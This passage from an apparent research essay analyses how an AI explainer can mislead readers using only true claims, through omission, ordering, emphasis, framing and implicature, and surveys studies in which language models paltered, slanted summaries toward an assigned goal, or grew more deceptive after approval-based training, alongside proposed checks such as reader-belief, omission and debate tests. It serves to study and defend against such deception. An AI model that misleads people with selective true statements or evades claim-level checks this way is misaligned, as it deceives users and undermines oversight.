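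An engineer who allows for a possible recall doesn't do much better. If 2% of pumps with the same test result and record have a recalled seal, the correct estimate from this information is 0.98 × 1/17 + 0.02 × 1/3, or about 6.4%. Printing the 33% next to the explanation would help, but the engineer might assume the system's estimates are cautious, and still wouldn't know that the seal needs replacing.

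Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants, whether or not its statements are true. For P-12, that is the gap between 5.9% and 33%. The gap depends on the reader, since the same two sentences wouldn't mislead an engineer who already knew about the recall. The claim-level check can't measure it, because Q(cᵢ | x) is a probability about the pump, not about what the reader believes.

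### Ways to mislead with true claims

The explanation above misleads by leaving out the recall. It passes because the rule covers only the claims in the text. Deleting a claim can never make an explanation break the rule or lower the probability that all its claims are true. The test of support doesn't catch the omission either, because both remaining facts change the chance of failure.

The order of the facts can mislead a reader even if the explanation includes all three. An engineer who reads about the test and the clean record first may decide that the pump is fine before reading about the recall. But order doesn't change what the facts logically imply, so a coherent Predictor gives no reason to prefer one order over another. It is also hard to say which order would be neutral. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) describes both a primacy bias, in which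 people prioritize what they read first, and a recency bias, in which they prioritize what they read last.

Emphasis can mislead in a similar way. The Explainer could spend four sentences on the pressure test, with the date, the gauge and the technician's name, and half a sentence on the seal, even though the test only halves the odds of failure while the recall multiplies them by 8. The explanation would still pass, because each extra detail is another true claim and the rule doesn't require the space a fact gets to match its importance.

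Loaded wording often disappears before the check begins. In "The chance of failure is just one in three", a splitter will probably discard "just" as opinion and keep the number. Sometimes two logically equivalent wordings also affect people differently. *CogBias* (2026) cites an example from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people choose differently between public health programmes depending on whether the same outcome is described as 200 people saved or 400 people who die. "P-12 has a 67% chance of lasting the year" and "P-12 has a 33% chance of failing this year" are also equivalent, so a Predictor that gave one a lower probability than the other would be incoherent.

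*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that answers with an overconfident tone shifted people's beliefs more, but were less effective at making them change sides.

An Explainer that has to mention the seal can also leave out the numbers. "The seal comes from a batch with some reported problems" sounds much milder than "The seal comes from a recalled batch, which multiplies the odds of failure by 8." A vaguer claim is always at least as probable as the exact one, so an explanation that is exact about good news and vague about bad news will easily pass the check.

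A text can imply a cause without using a causal word. Suppose the Explainer writes, "A technician tightened the casing bolts in March. The vibration stopped in March." Most readers will conclude that loose bolts caused the vibration, although it came from a nearby compressor that the factory shut down that month. A splitter can turn "because" into a separate claim for the Predictor to check, but this text has no "because". Yi gives the example of a political post with accurate figures for changes in US poverty under Donald Trump and Joe Biden. The post encouraged readers to credit one president's policies and blame the other's, with too little attention to the pandemic and the temporary relief programmes.

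Finally, a true answer can mislead because of the question it follows. If the engineer asks, "Has the manufacturer recalled any part of this pump?" and the Explainer replies, "The pump passed its pressure test in March," the engineer will probably take that as a no. The philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences by the assumptions people make in conversation, for example that a speaker is being relevant and is giving as much information as the listener needs. He called the unstated conclusion an implicature. It isn't part of what the sentence states, since the Explainer could add "and the manufacturer has recalled its seal" without contradicting itself. The Predictor is therefore right to give the sentence 0.98. (Attributed claims can work like this too, when "The engineers say it will last" stands in for evidence that it will.)

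Implicature also helps explain why omission misleads so effectively. A reader who expects to be told anything important will assume the seal is ordinary if the explanation doesn't mention it.

### How far omission can go

Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020) proved in *Deception through Half-Truths* that omission alone can distort a forecast almost as much as possible. In their model, an attacker sees a set of yes-or-no facts and can hide some but can't change any. The reader applies Bayes' rule correctly to the remaining facts and assumes that nobody observed the hidden ones. Estornell and colleagues constructed cases in which the average distance between the reader's forecast and the correct one approaches its maximum possible value as the number of facts grows.

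In a version of their construction, a machine has 1,000 parts and will fail if any of them is defective. Each part has a 0.69% chance of being defective, independently of the others, so an engineer with no other information should be 99.9% sure that at least one is. Seven parts are in fact defective. The Explainer truthfully reports that each of the other 993 is sound, and doesn't mention the seven. The engineer then calculates the chance that those seven are sound too as 0.9931⁷, or about 95%, and so goes from being nearly certain that the machine will fail to being fairly confident that it won't.

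The result depends on the reader not suspecting that anything was left out. An engineer who knew that the Explainer left out defective parts would draw the opposite conclusion from the same report. But the engineer can do this only by knowing what the report could have contained. It is easy to notice that seven parts are missing from a numbered list of 1,000, but much harder to notice that an explanation of P-12's condition omits the seal batch.

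Which parts a report omits matters more than how many. If the Explainer had left out seven parts at random, the report would almost certainly have mentioned some of the defects. Estornell and colleagues also proved that, unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm for choosing which facts to hide can guarantee a result within any polynomial factor of the best one in every case. But the choice is easy for the pump, because only one of its three facts raises the odds of failure, and an Explainer could reassure the engineer by leaving that fact out.

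### What true but misleading answers do to people

Human readers don't apply Bayes' rule this mechanically, so it helps to look at how they respond to misleading truths from other people. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) studied paltering, which they define as the active use of truthful statements to give a misleading impression. It differs from lying because the statements are true, and from keeping quiet because the speaker says something from which the listener can draw the wrong conclusion.

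In one experiment, 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land and negotiated face to face with a buyer. The buyer was secretly working for the researchers and planned a commercial development, which made the land much more valuable. Each student asked whether the buyer would use the land commercially. Some buyers told the truth and some lied. Others paltered, meaning they misled the student with true statements such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

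| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price the sellers would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Paltering | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The differences between paltering (misleading someone with true statements) and lying were not statistically significant, so sellers were hardly any safer when the buyer's words were true. The sellers didn't notice anything wrong either. They trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally until the researchers revealed the real plan.

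People also seem to prefer paltering to lying. In another experiment, 550 participants imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start in the past year, and a buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Of the participants who could either tell the truth or lie, 55% lied. Others could either tell the truth or palter, by saying that the car drove smoothly and had started without trouble in freezing weather. Of these, 71% paltered, even though the rules gave paltering a lower chance of making the sale (60%) than lying (80%).

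One of the paper's five authors, Francesca Gino, has been accused of data fraud in other papers, which she denies. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a public record of who collected the paper's data, three of the other four authors say she wasn't involved in collecting the data for these two experiments, and the fourth doesn't know.

Paltering means deliberately misleading someone with true statements. An Explainer could make the same statements without intending to deceive anyone, and a reader who took them at face value would be just as misled.

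### True events in a false order

Claim-by-claim checkers can barely detect some of these methods. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a benchmark called MontageLie from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o mini split each summary into events, and the researchers shuffled the events by a controlled amount. The model then wrote a new story, adding one event at a time in the shuffled order.

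In one true summary, Mike is violent towards Amy, and afterwards they break up and Amy goes out with John. A false version rearranges the events so that Amy goes out with John before Mike is violent. Every event in it happened, but the new order makes Amy seem to have provoked Mike, which shifts some of the blame onto her.

Zheng and colleagues then tested whether automatic checkers gave higher scores to the true summaries than to the false stories. They measured the probability that a true text scores higher than a false one, so guessing gives 50%. FActScore, which splits a text into atomic facts and checks each one, reached 50.5%. Checkers that work on whole sentences did slightly better, at up to 56.6%. GPT-4o mini did best, at 64.2%, when it judged each text as a whole, but its score fell to 58.6% for the stories with the fewest changes of order.

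These are small or older models, so a current one would probably do better on whole texts. But it wouldn't fix the claim-by-claim method, because both versions contain the same atomic facts.

The false stories may not consist only of true claims, though. The model was told that each new event happened after the ones already in the text, so a story may state or clearly imply that Mike became violent after Amy went out with John, which is false. If the splitter kept "after" as part of a claim, the Predictor could catch this. The benchmark is therefore strong evidence that splitting loses information about time, but weaker evidence about texts whose claims are all true even after a careful split. An example of such a text for P-12 is "The vibration stopped after a technician tightened the bolts", which could be true in every respect and still give the wrong idea of the cause.

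### How language models frame a fixed set of facts

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on misleading framing by language models. The researchers wrote 160 scenarios, 20 in each of eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. In each scenario, someone faces a decision, such as whether to join a health insurance plan, and an institution wants a particular outcome. Each scenario includes six facts, three that favour the institution's goal and three that count against it. GPT-5.5 drafted the facts, at least one researcher reviewed each one, and the benchmark treats them all as true.

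Each model summarised the six facts twice, in the same shuffled order, once under neutral instructions and once under instructions that gave it a role and an institutional goal. The neutral instructions asked for a concise summary to support the decision, using only the facts provided. For the insurance plan, the assigned role was an enrolment specialist whose programme aimed to enrol more families. The instructions never asked the model to mislead anyone, and the researchers excluded goals that explicitly called for deception. They tested 12 configurations of GPT-5.4, DeepSeek v4, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models, some with a reasoning mode switched on.

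They compared the two summaries on five scales. Each figure below is the score with the goal minus the score without it, so a positive figure means that the summary written with the goal favoured the institution more or, on the scale for lost numbers, lost more detail.

| Scale | What it measures | Average change | Range across the 12 configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Share of favourable facts included, minus share of adverse facts included | 0.006 | −0.004 to 0.031 |
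| Emphasis | Share of the text about favourable facts, minus share about adverse facts | 0.056 | −0.028 to 0.146 |
| Ordering | Share of favourable–adverse pairs in which the favourable fact comes first | 0.106 | 0.035 to 0.171 |
| Lost numbers | Share of the numbers in the facts that the summary leaves out | 0.016 | −0.005 to 0.039 |
| Framing | Average score for wording, from −1 (against the goal) to 1 (for the goal) | 0.202 | 0.146 to 0.305 |

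Six facts make nine pairs of one favourable and one adverse fact, so the average change in ordering is equivalent to about one pair per summary switching places. The change in framing is equivalent to one in five mentions of a fact going from neutral to favourable wording. By contrast, the change in selection is equivalent to omitting one more adverse fact from about one summary in 50.

The shift in framing was statistically significant for all 12 configurations, the shift in ordering for 11, and the shift in emphasis for 7. Framing had the largest measured shift, but its scale is twice as wide as the ordering scale, so it isn't clear that wording changed more than order did. Both clearly changed more than selection.

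A completeness check would miss most of this problem, because the summaries written with a goal still included 98.5% of the adverse facts, compared with 99.6% for the neutral ones. A check that required all six facts would have passed 92.9% of the summaries with a goal. When Giannouris and colleagues looked only at scenarios where both summaries contained all six facts, the shift in ordering was about as large as before.

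In the insurance plan example, one adverse fact was that a family could have to pay up to $8,900 a year, which the summary with the goal called "just $8,900". Another was that the plan covered services outside its network only in listed emergencies, which the summary called an "emergency safety net". The claim-level check would pass both once a splitter had reduced them to their factual content. It might catch the summary's added claim that the network restriction keeps premiums low, because none of the six facts supports it.

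The neutral summary of the same plan described the $8,900 limit as "high", so it wasn't entirely neutral. The scores are differences between the two summaries, so some of the measured shift may come from neutral summaries that lean towards caution.

The framing scores also depend on a model judge, the small model Qwen3-8B, which matched sentences to facts and then rated each sentence's wording as favourable to the goal, neutral or unfavourable. It agreed with a human check on 97.8% of the matching decisions, but on only 79 of 100 framing ratings. Because some of the tested models were also from the Qwen family, the researchers had Llama 3.1 70B re-rate the wording of two models' summaries. The measured shifts grew from 0.185 to 0.294 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.234 to 0.315 for Llama 3.1 8B. The direction of the effect therefore seems reliable, but its size depends a good deal on the judge.

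To find out whether high scores meant misleading summaries, the researchers gave two people the 25 pairs of summaries with the highest scores and the 25 with the lowest, without telling them which summary in each pair had been written with a goal. The readers, who could see all six facts, said that the summary written with a goal gave too favourable an impression in 56% of their judgements on the high-scoring pairs and 14% on the low-scoring pairs. A high score is therefore a useful warning, but not proof, that a summary is misleading. Nobody tested what a person who saw only the summary would have believed.

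Larger models and reasoning modes didn't reliably reduce the distortion. The field mattered more. The distortion was strongest in media, workplace and finance scenarios, and most models showed almost none in law.

### Persuasion with mostly accurate claims

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four persuasion experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against it. Participants rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion. In the first three experiments, an AI system with web access also rated the accuracy of the chatbot's claims.

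| Version of GPT-4o | False claims when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing for it | Change in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | 22.8% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | 5.9% | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Telling the chatbot to be accurate made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting the theories, without significantly weakening its arguments against them. Part of the reduction came from the 15% of conversations in which it didn't argue for the theory, and often argued against it. In the other conversations it still had 64% of the standard version's effect, although 91% of the theories that participants named in these experiments were false. Costello and colleagues conclude that the chatbot paltered by stressing suggestive facts, leaving out context and placing true claims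 side by side so that they implied something false.

This does not quite test the claim-level check, because a strict check would have blocked many of these conversations. The chatbot made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, and 5.9% of them were false, an average of 0.7 false claims each time. But false claims don't seem to explain the whole effect, since belief in the theory still rose by 5.1 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims.

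False beliefs that come from true claims may also be harder to correct. In the first two experiments, a second conversation that rebutted the chatbot's false claims lowered belief below its starting level. A text with only true claims has no false claims to rebut, so a correction would have to supply the missing context.

The fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1, although 41% of Claude's claims were false compared with 89% of Gemini's. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14.0 points. The models differ in many other ways, but the comparison gives no evidence that making more false claims persuades people more.

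In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study of political arguments, the most persuasive conditions produced 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6. More of the claims were also inaccurate, 29.7% compared with 16.0%. But after accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no evidence that inaccurate ones made the arguments more persuasive. If persuasion depends mostly on the number of claims, a misleading argument may keep much of its force after the false ones are removed.

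### Would a system without goals frame facts misleadingly?

The Predictor returns only a number, so it can't mislead through its wording. It is unclear whether the Explainer would use misleading words, or leave out important facts, if it had no goal of its own.

The Explainer might mislead readers less in this way if developers trained it under the rule that Bengio and colleagues set for the Predictor, with no reward for the effects of its answers. Training would then not reward it for calming a worried manager. The shifts in JANUS appeared when the researchers added a goal, and without one, mistakes of framing may be less likely to point in the same direction. If the Explainer leaves out facts at random to save space, some explanations will be too reassuring and others too alarming.

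But an Explainer could leave out the recall without any intent to mislead. The statements that most improve the Predictor's answer are ones it is uncertain about, and it already assigns 98% probability to P-12's seal being from the recalled batch. Stating that fact would therefore help the Predictor little, even though the engineer, who has never heard of the recall, needs it more than any other.

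The distortion may also come from imitation. An Explainer learns to write from existing text, much of it written by people who want to sell, reassure or avoid blame. The Scientist AI's records of who said what should keep the Predictor from treating a supplier's brochure as fact, but they don't stop the Explainer from copying the brochure's style. Imitation would fit the JANUS results, in which distortion was strongest in fields such as finance and media, where persuasive writing is common, and weakest in law, where readers expect caution. It would also fit the neutral summary that described $8,900 as "high" even though the instructions didn't ask for anyone to be discouraged. Neither observation proves that imitation was the cause, since the models also had other kinds of training.

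A text can be just as persuasive when it isn't meant to persuade. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot instructed to talk people out of conspiracy theories was not detectably more effective than one that only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, which lowered belief by 11.6 points. Those facts moved people towards the truth, but a one-sided selection could presumably move them just as far away from it, whatever the reason for the selection.

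Approval is probably the more serious source, because it pushes the errors in one direction. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when developers train small Llama models to satisfy users. In simulated shopping conversations, a model knew a product's features and the user could see only its price. After the training, more than 80% of the answers got a perfect rating, but paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, had increased by 57.8%. It increased much less on two other benchmarks, by 7.9% and 4.1%. In a typical example from the paper, an assistant praises an investment fund's strong past returns and leaves out its high risks.

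The harm from paltering also nearly doubled after the training, making it the most harmful of the four kinds of misleading language in the study. Before the training, paltering and unverified claims had reduced the benefit users got from their purchases by similar amounts. These results depend on a model's judgement of what counts as paltering, and human raters agreed with each other only slightly better than chance. Paltering also occurred before the training, so approval can't be its only cause.

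The same training led the models to make more false statements. When a product lacked the feature the user wanted, one model claimed the product had it in 12% of cases before training and 68% afterwards. The model's internal probabilities seemed to remain about as accurate as before, but its statements no longer matched them. The claim-level check is well suited to catching such false statements, but if developers keep rewarding approval, an Explainer that can no longer please the reader with a false claim can still do so with a selection of true ones. At the factory, the account that blames the night shift would fail the check because its probability is 0.04, and the staff's next favourite might well be the one that mentions only the passed test and the clean record.

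## Checks on the explanation as a whole

An explanation that mentions only P-12's passed test and clean record contains nothing false, so a checker who tests only its claims will not reject it. The checker can instead compare the Predictor's answer with what the explanation leads a reader to believe, or compare the explanation with others that a writer could have produced from the same facts.

### The reader-belief test

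The reader-belief test compares R(y | explanation), the probability a reader assigns to the conclusion y after reading the explanation, with Q(y). The checker needs the explanation with its number removed, the Predictor's answer, and a reader who knows about as much as the intended one. The checker shows the reader the text, asks how likely P-12 is to fail within the year, and calculates the gap between R and Q. For an engineer who assumes the seal is ordinary, R is 0.059 and Q is 0.33, so the gap is 0.27. A factory might withhold any explanation with a gap above 0.1.

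Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, tried something very similar. They had pairs of language models hold conversations, for instance between a seller and a possible buyer of a house. Each house had a list of features that were either true or false of it, and a model estimated the listener's belief about each one. The score for a conversation was

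(D_after − D_before) / n,

where D is the total distance between the listener's beliefs and the truth, and n is the number of messages the speaker sent. A positive score means that the conversation moved the listener away from the truth. Subtracting D_before matters, because a speaker isn't to blame for mistakes the listener already had.

Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with this score and at 0.61 with a count of false statements, so the effect on the listener seems to capture something that counting falsehoods misses. (A simpler score, for how far the listener's beliefs moved in any direction, reached 0.74. With 60 conversations, the difference between 0.79 and 0.74 could easily be chance.)

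Abdulhai and colleagues knew the true features of each house, but nobody knows yet whether P-12 will fail, so the reader-belief test has to use Q(y) in place of the true outcome. An explanation that accurately conveys the Predictor's mistake will therefore score well.

A text can also bring the reader to the right number for the wrong reason. Suppose the Explainer leaves out the recall but describes an old vibration report at length. The engineer might then arrive at 33%, which closes the gap, but replace the bearings. So the checker should ask about more than the conclusion, as Abdulhai and colleagues did. Two obvious questions here are "Is the seal from a recalled batch?" and "Would new bearings help?", and the Predictor can answer both for comparison.

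### Printing the probability beside the text

If the explanation appears next to the Predictor's 33%, a reader who fully trusts that number will answer 33% regardless of the text. If a reader instead gives the text and the number equal weight, averaging the log-odds of 1 to 16 from the text and 1 to 2 from the number gives odds of about 1 to 5.7, or 15%. This reduces the gap between the reader's answer and the Predictor's from 0.27 to 0.18.

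Printing the number takes little effort and is probably worth doing in every case. But it makes the test less sensitive to the wording, so the checker should run the test with the number to estimate how wrong readers will actually be, and again without it to measure the effect of the wording alone. The factory would have to find out how much weight its own staff give a printed number.

### Human and simulated readers

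The most direct way to measure R is to ask some engineers who haven't seen P-12's file. If their estimates have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, the average of nine engineers has a standard error of 5 points, which is small enough to detect a gap of 27 points but not one of 5. Asking engineers about every explanation would be far too slow, so most checks would need a simulated reader, which is a language model given the explanation and a description of what the engineer knows, but not the file.

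Simulated readers can be too accurate to stand in for real ones. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who read a debate about a disputed factual claim judged it correctly 70.1% of the time. GPT-4o without special instructions did about as well, at 69.8%. Models given human-like personas, which should have made them more like real readers, reached 78.5%. If an explanation misleads people but not the simulated reader, the measured gap will be small and the explanation will pass.

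Simulated readers can also stick to false beliefs more than people do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief about a technology, then showed it a debate on a related question. The model answered correctly 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards, while human judges in the same study became more accurate. The factory should therefore compare its simulated readers with real engineers on a sample of explanations, including some known to be misleading.

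Yi found that models could often work out what readers were likely to conclude from a political post, but were much less reliable at identifying how the post misled them, especially when it misled by omission. A simulated reader may therefore be able to estimate the gap but not explain it.

### The omission test

The omission test looks for the missing fact directly. The checker starts with facts in the pump's file that the Predictor considers very likely and the explanation doesn't mention. It adds each fact z to the explanation in turn, gets the reader's new belief, and ranks the facts by

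| log-odds R(y | explanation, z) − log-odds R(y | explanation) |.

Learning about the recalled seal raises the engineer's odds of failure from 1:16 to 1:2, a factor of 8, or a change of ln 8 ≈ 2.1 in log-odds. Learning the pump's colour doesn't change the odds. The factory could require the Explainer to mention any fact that would at least double the reader's odds or cut them by at least half, a change of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.7 in log-odds in either direction.

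The result depends heavily on what the reader already knows. The table shows how much the same fact shifts the views of readers who start with different beliefs about the seal.

| Reader's probability that the seal is recalled | Belief in failure before learning of the recall | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.9% | 2.08 |
| 2% | 6.4% | 1.98 |
| 50% | 19.6% | 0.72 |
| 98% | 32.8% | 0.02 |

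The last row shows the Predictor's own position. A checker that used Q in place of R would be the easiest to build, but it would rank the recall among the least important facts in the file. The checker needs a separate estimate of the reader's knowledge, and it is safer to underestimate that knowledge than to overestimate it. Engineers who had already heard about the recall would then get a longer explanation.

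A checker that adds facts one at a time can miss facts that matter only together. "Seals from this batch crack above 80 degrees" may not worry an engineer who thinks the pump runs cool, and "P-12 runs above 80 degrees" may not worry one who thinks the seal can withstand that heat. A fact can also move the reader a long way in the wrong direction, so the checker should prefer facts that bring the reader's probability closer to Q(y).

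The hardest part is probably drawing up the list of candidates. The Explainer shouldn't do this alone, because whatever made it omit a fact from the text may also make it leave that fact off the list. A checklist of common omissions could help. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) identified eight common types in a sample of 1,000 English and Chinese news articles, including missing comparisons, understated risks and unmentioned responsibility. For the pump, checking for missing comparisons would prompt a search for how often similar pumps fail. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes a misinformation detector that writes out the missing fact instead of only labelling the type of gap. This would suit the omission test well, because the Predictor can check a written fact and the Explainer can add it to the explanation.

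### Detecting half-truths

The best evidence that software can find misleading omissions comes from political fact-checking. *The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) describes TRACER, a system that re-examines claims an ordinary fact-checking model has already judged. In the paper's example, a politician says that unemployment is at a 50-year low and that this shows the government's policies are working. The figure is accurate, but the politician doesn't mention that most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work.

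TRACER first sorts the evidence into sentences that the claim reflects and sentences that it omits. It then infers the claim's implied message and lists assumptions that the message needs. Finally, for each assumption, it checks whether the message would still hold if the assumption were false. If not, omitted evidence about that assumption counts as critical. For P-12, the implied message is that the pump is in good condition, and one assumption is that the seal is ordinary. The recall is critical because it contradicts that assumption.

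Tang and colleagues tested TRACER on 2,000 recent claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. They added it to several models, including HiSS, which splits each claim into smaller ones and checks them in turn, much like the claim-level check. TRACER raised HiSS's accuracy from 78.3% to 81.9% and its macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for true, half-true and false claims) from 59.4 to 65.7. Across the models tested, it raised the F1 score for half-true claims by up to 16 points.

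The macro-F1 is more informative than the accuracy, because 1,501 of the test claims were false and a model that labelled every claim false would have been 75% accurate. Only 93 claims were fully true, so the test is also weak evidence of how often TRACER would wrongly flag a fair explanation. The evidence came from PolitiFact's own articles, so a journalist had already found the missing facts, whereas a checker at the factory would have to find them in the file.

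An earlier detector's performance depended on the evidence it was given. In *Beware of deception*, Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier that reached an F1 of 0.82 with one or two relevant sentences of evidence, but only 0.72 with the fact-checkers' full justification. Some of the shorter evidence gave away the answer, though, such as one example stating that an advertisement "exaggerates". Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the paragraphs in which PolitiFact gives its ruling.

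Singamsetty and colleagues also trained a model to repair half-truths by replacing the misleading part of a claim with words based on the evidence, and they reported a success rate of 85%. One of their examples is the claim that electronic gadgets will be mandatory for a census, which omits that the government will supply them. The Explainer could often make a similar repair by adding a sentence about the seal.

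### Comparison with a neutral rewrite

The omission test can't detect slant in an explanation that contains every important fact. To detect slant, the checker can give the same facts to a second writer with neutral instructions, show the two versions to different readers, and compare their beliefs. If readers of the original put the chance of failure at 15% and readers of the rewrite put it at 30%, the order, emphasis or wording of the original probably accounts for the difference. Several rewrites are better than one, because even neutral texts vary.

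Giannouris and colleagues used paired texts like these in JANUS, where wording and order changed much more than the choice of facts. Their method also provides measurements that don't require a reader. Emphasis, for example, can be scored as the number of words on reassuring facts minus the number on worrying ones, divided by the total of the two. If the original has 60 words on the pressure test and clean record and 12 on the recall, it scores (60 − 12) / (60 + 12), or 0.67. If a neutral rewrite has 40 and 20 words, it scores 0.33, so the original leans towards reassurance by 0.33 more than the rewrite. The Predictor can first identify which facts are reassuring by testing whether each one lowers the chance of failure.

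Giannouris and colleagues gave their neutral writer no job title, because a role such as "enrolment specialist" already suggests a goal. For the same reason, the factory shouldn't ask its second writer to act as the manager who bought the seals. A writer without a role can still have a slant, and if it shares the Explainer's slant, the comparison will show no difference. A rewrite based only on the explanation's claims will also leave out whatever the explanation left out, so the checker should request another based on the whole file.

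### An explanation from the other side

The checker can use an opponent instead of a neutral writer. The opponent gets the first explanation and the same file, and writes the best case for a different conclusion. A reader then sees both texts and gives a new probability. If the first explanation includes only the test and the clean record, the opponent will presumably bring up the recall, and the reader's estimate should rise from 6% to about 33%.

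Research on AI debate offers some evidence about this. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer, which may be wrong. An ordinary explanation is much closer to consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that, in an earlier experiment, many of the human judges' mistakes in consultancy happened because the advocate had obscured the relevant evidence.

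Carro and colleagues ran both formats with questions about unfamiliar technologies, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the arguments, and the judges answered each question before and after reading them.

| Judge | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
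| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | One advocate | 84.4% | 76.6% |

Reading debates improved people's accuracy, but reading a single advocate did not. The people who read debates started with a lower score, so they had more room to improve, and they were still wrong about 42% of the time afterwards. Claude's accuracy fell after debates. The drop was not statistically significant, but the other results give little reason to expect debate to help every model that acts as a judge.

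Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points for three of five combinations of models and made no clear difference for the other two. In the successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of only summarising them. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange, so this test would need fairly little compute. The study covered only five combinations, so these conditions for success are still a hypothesis.

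In these experiments the judge had to decide whether an answer was right, but the engineer needs a probability, so forcing an opponent to disagree is risky. If the first explanation is already fair, the opponent may push the reader from 33% to 50% without adding any facts. Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree, and the factory should let its opponent agree too. The checker should also look at whether the opponent adds new facts. A new fact such as the recall is a reason to revise the explanation, but a change in the reader's belief without new facts may only show that the opponent writes well.

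The evidence is mixed on whether the truth has an advantage in such debates. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued most persuasively for positions they believed. But when Carro and colleagues had three copies of one model discuss a debate as judges, a judge who alone held the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who alone held the wrong answer gave it up 18% of the time. The pattern reversed when the three judges were different models. *Debating the Unspoken*, by Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), applies debate to half-truths by having two opposing debaters argue from the same evidence before a neutral judge.

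### Fixed templates

A template removes most of the Explainer's freedom before it writes anything. An ordinary program takes the facts with the largest effects on the forecast, sorts them by size, and puts each into the same form of words. For P-12 it might print "The chance of failure within a year is 33%", followed by this table:

| Fact | Chance of failure without it | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|
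| The seal is from a recalled batch, not an ordinary one | 6% | 33% |
| The pump passed its pressure test | 50% | 33% |
| The model has a clean record at other sites | 50% | 33% |

With a template, the Explainer can't put the recall last, describe it vaguely or spend four sentences on the pressure test. The JANUS results suggest that this would help, but the evidence is indirect because nobody in that study read a template.

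Somebody still has to choose the facts in a template, so it needs the omission test as much as free text does. Its designer also chooses the framing, such as whether to report the chance of failure or of survival, and any slant in those choices will affect every explanation. Templates are also bad at describing how facts combine. A reader might add up the changes in the table (+27, −17 and −17 percentage points), but the total has no useful meaning. The table also omits the fact that heat makes this type of seal brittle, which an engineer might need to know to prevent the next failure. A sensible compromise would be to print the template first, with any free text below it.

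### Using the tests without training on them

Most of these tests depend on what a reader will believe, which is a consequence of the explanation. Training on them therefore conflicts with the Scientist AI rule against rewarding a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. Using simulated readers doesn't avoid the conflict, because the rule covers predicted consequences as well as real ones.

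Bengio and colleagues wrote the rule for the Predictor, so it doesn't literally cover a component that only writes text. But their Explainer also proposes the statements that the system averages over, and they use Q for both the resulting average and the network's direct answer. Rewarding the Explainer for its effect on readers could therefore change the forecasts by changing which statements it proposes.

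The rules are different at release, where Bengio and colleagues describe the design's gate against harm as deliberately sensitive to consequences. They allow this sensitivity because the gate's criterion is explicit and auditable. Their examples of acceptable criteria include fixed sets of evaluation questions and the Predictor's own harm estimates. They don't mention readers' beliefs, but a published rule such as "withhold any explanation with a gap above 0.1" seems to meet the same conditions.

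The Predictor could also serve as the simulated reader. The checker would query it for the probability that "an engineer who reads this text will write down an estimate below 10%", marking the release of the text as an intervention. The design allows this because it lets the Predictor forecast the effects of outputs.

A release test can still act much like training. A system that releases whichever of 1,000 drafts has the smallest gap is selecting texts for how well they influence a reader. The factory should therefore limit the number of drafts, as with the claim-level check.

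The case for going further and training on the gap is that it appears to work. Abdulhai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to sell houses, with a penalty for moving the buyer's beliefs away from the truth. It scored 0.11 for misleading the buyer, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version. The target also matters. A salesperson is usually rewarded for a sale, whereas this model received the most reward when the buyer believed the truth. Developers who refuse to train on readers' beliefs may end up with an Explainer that has learned its style from advertising or from readers' approval.

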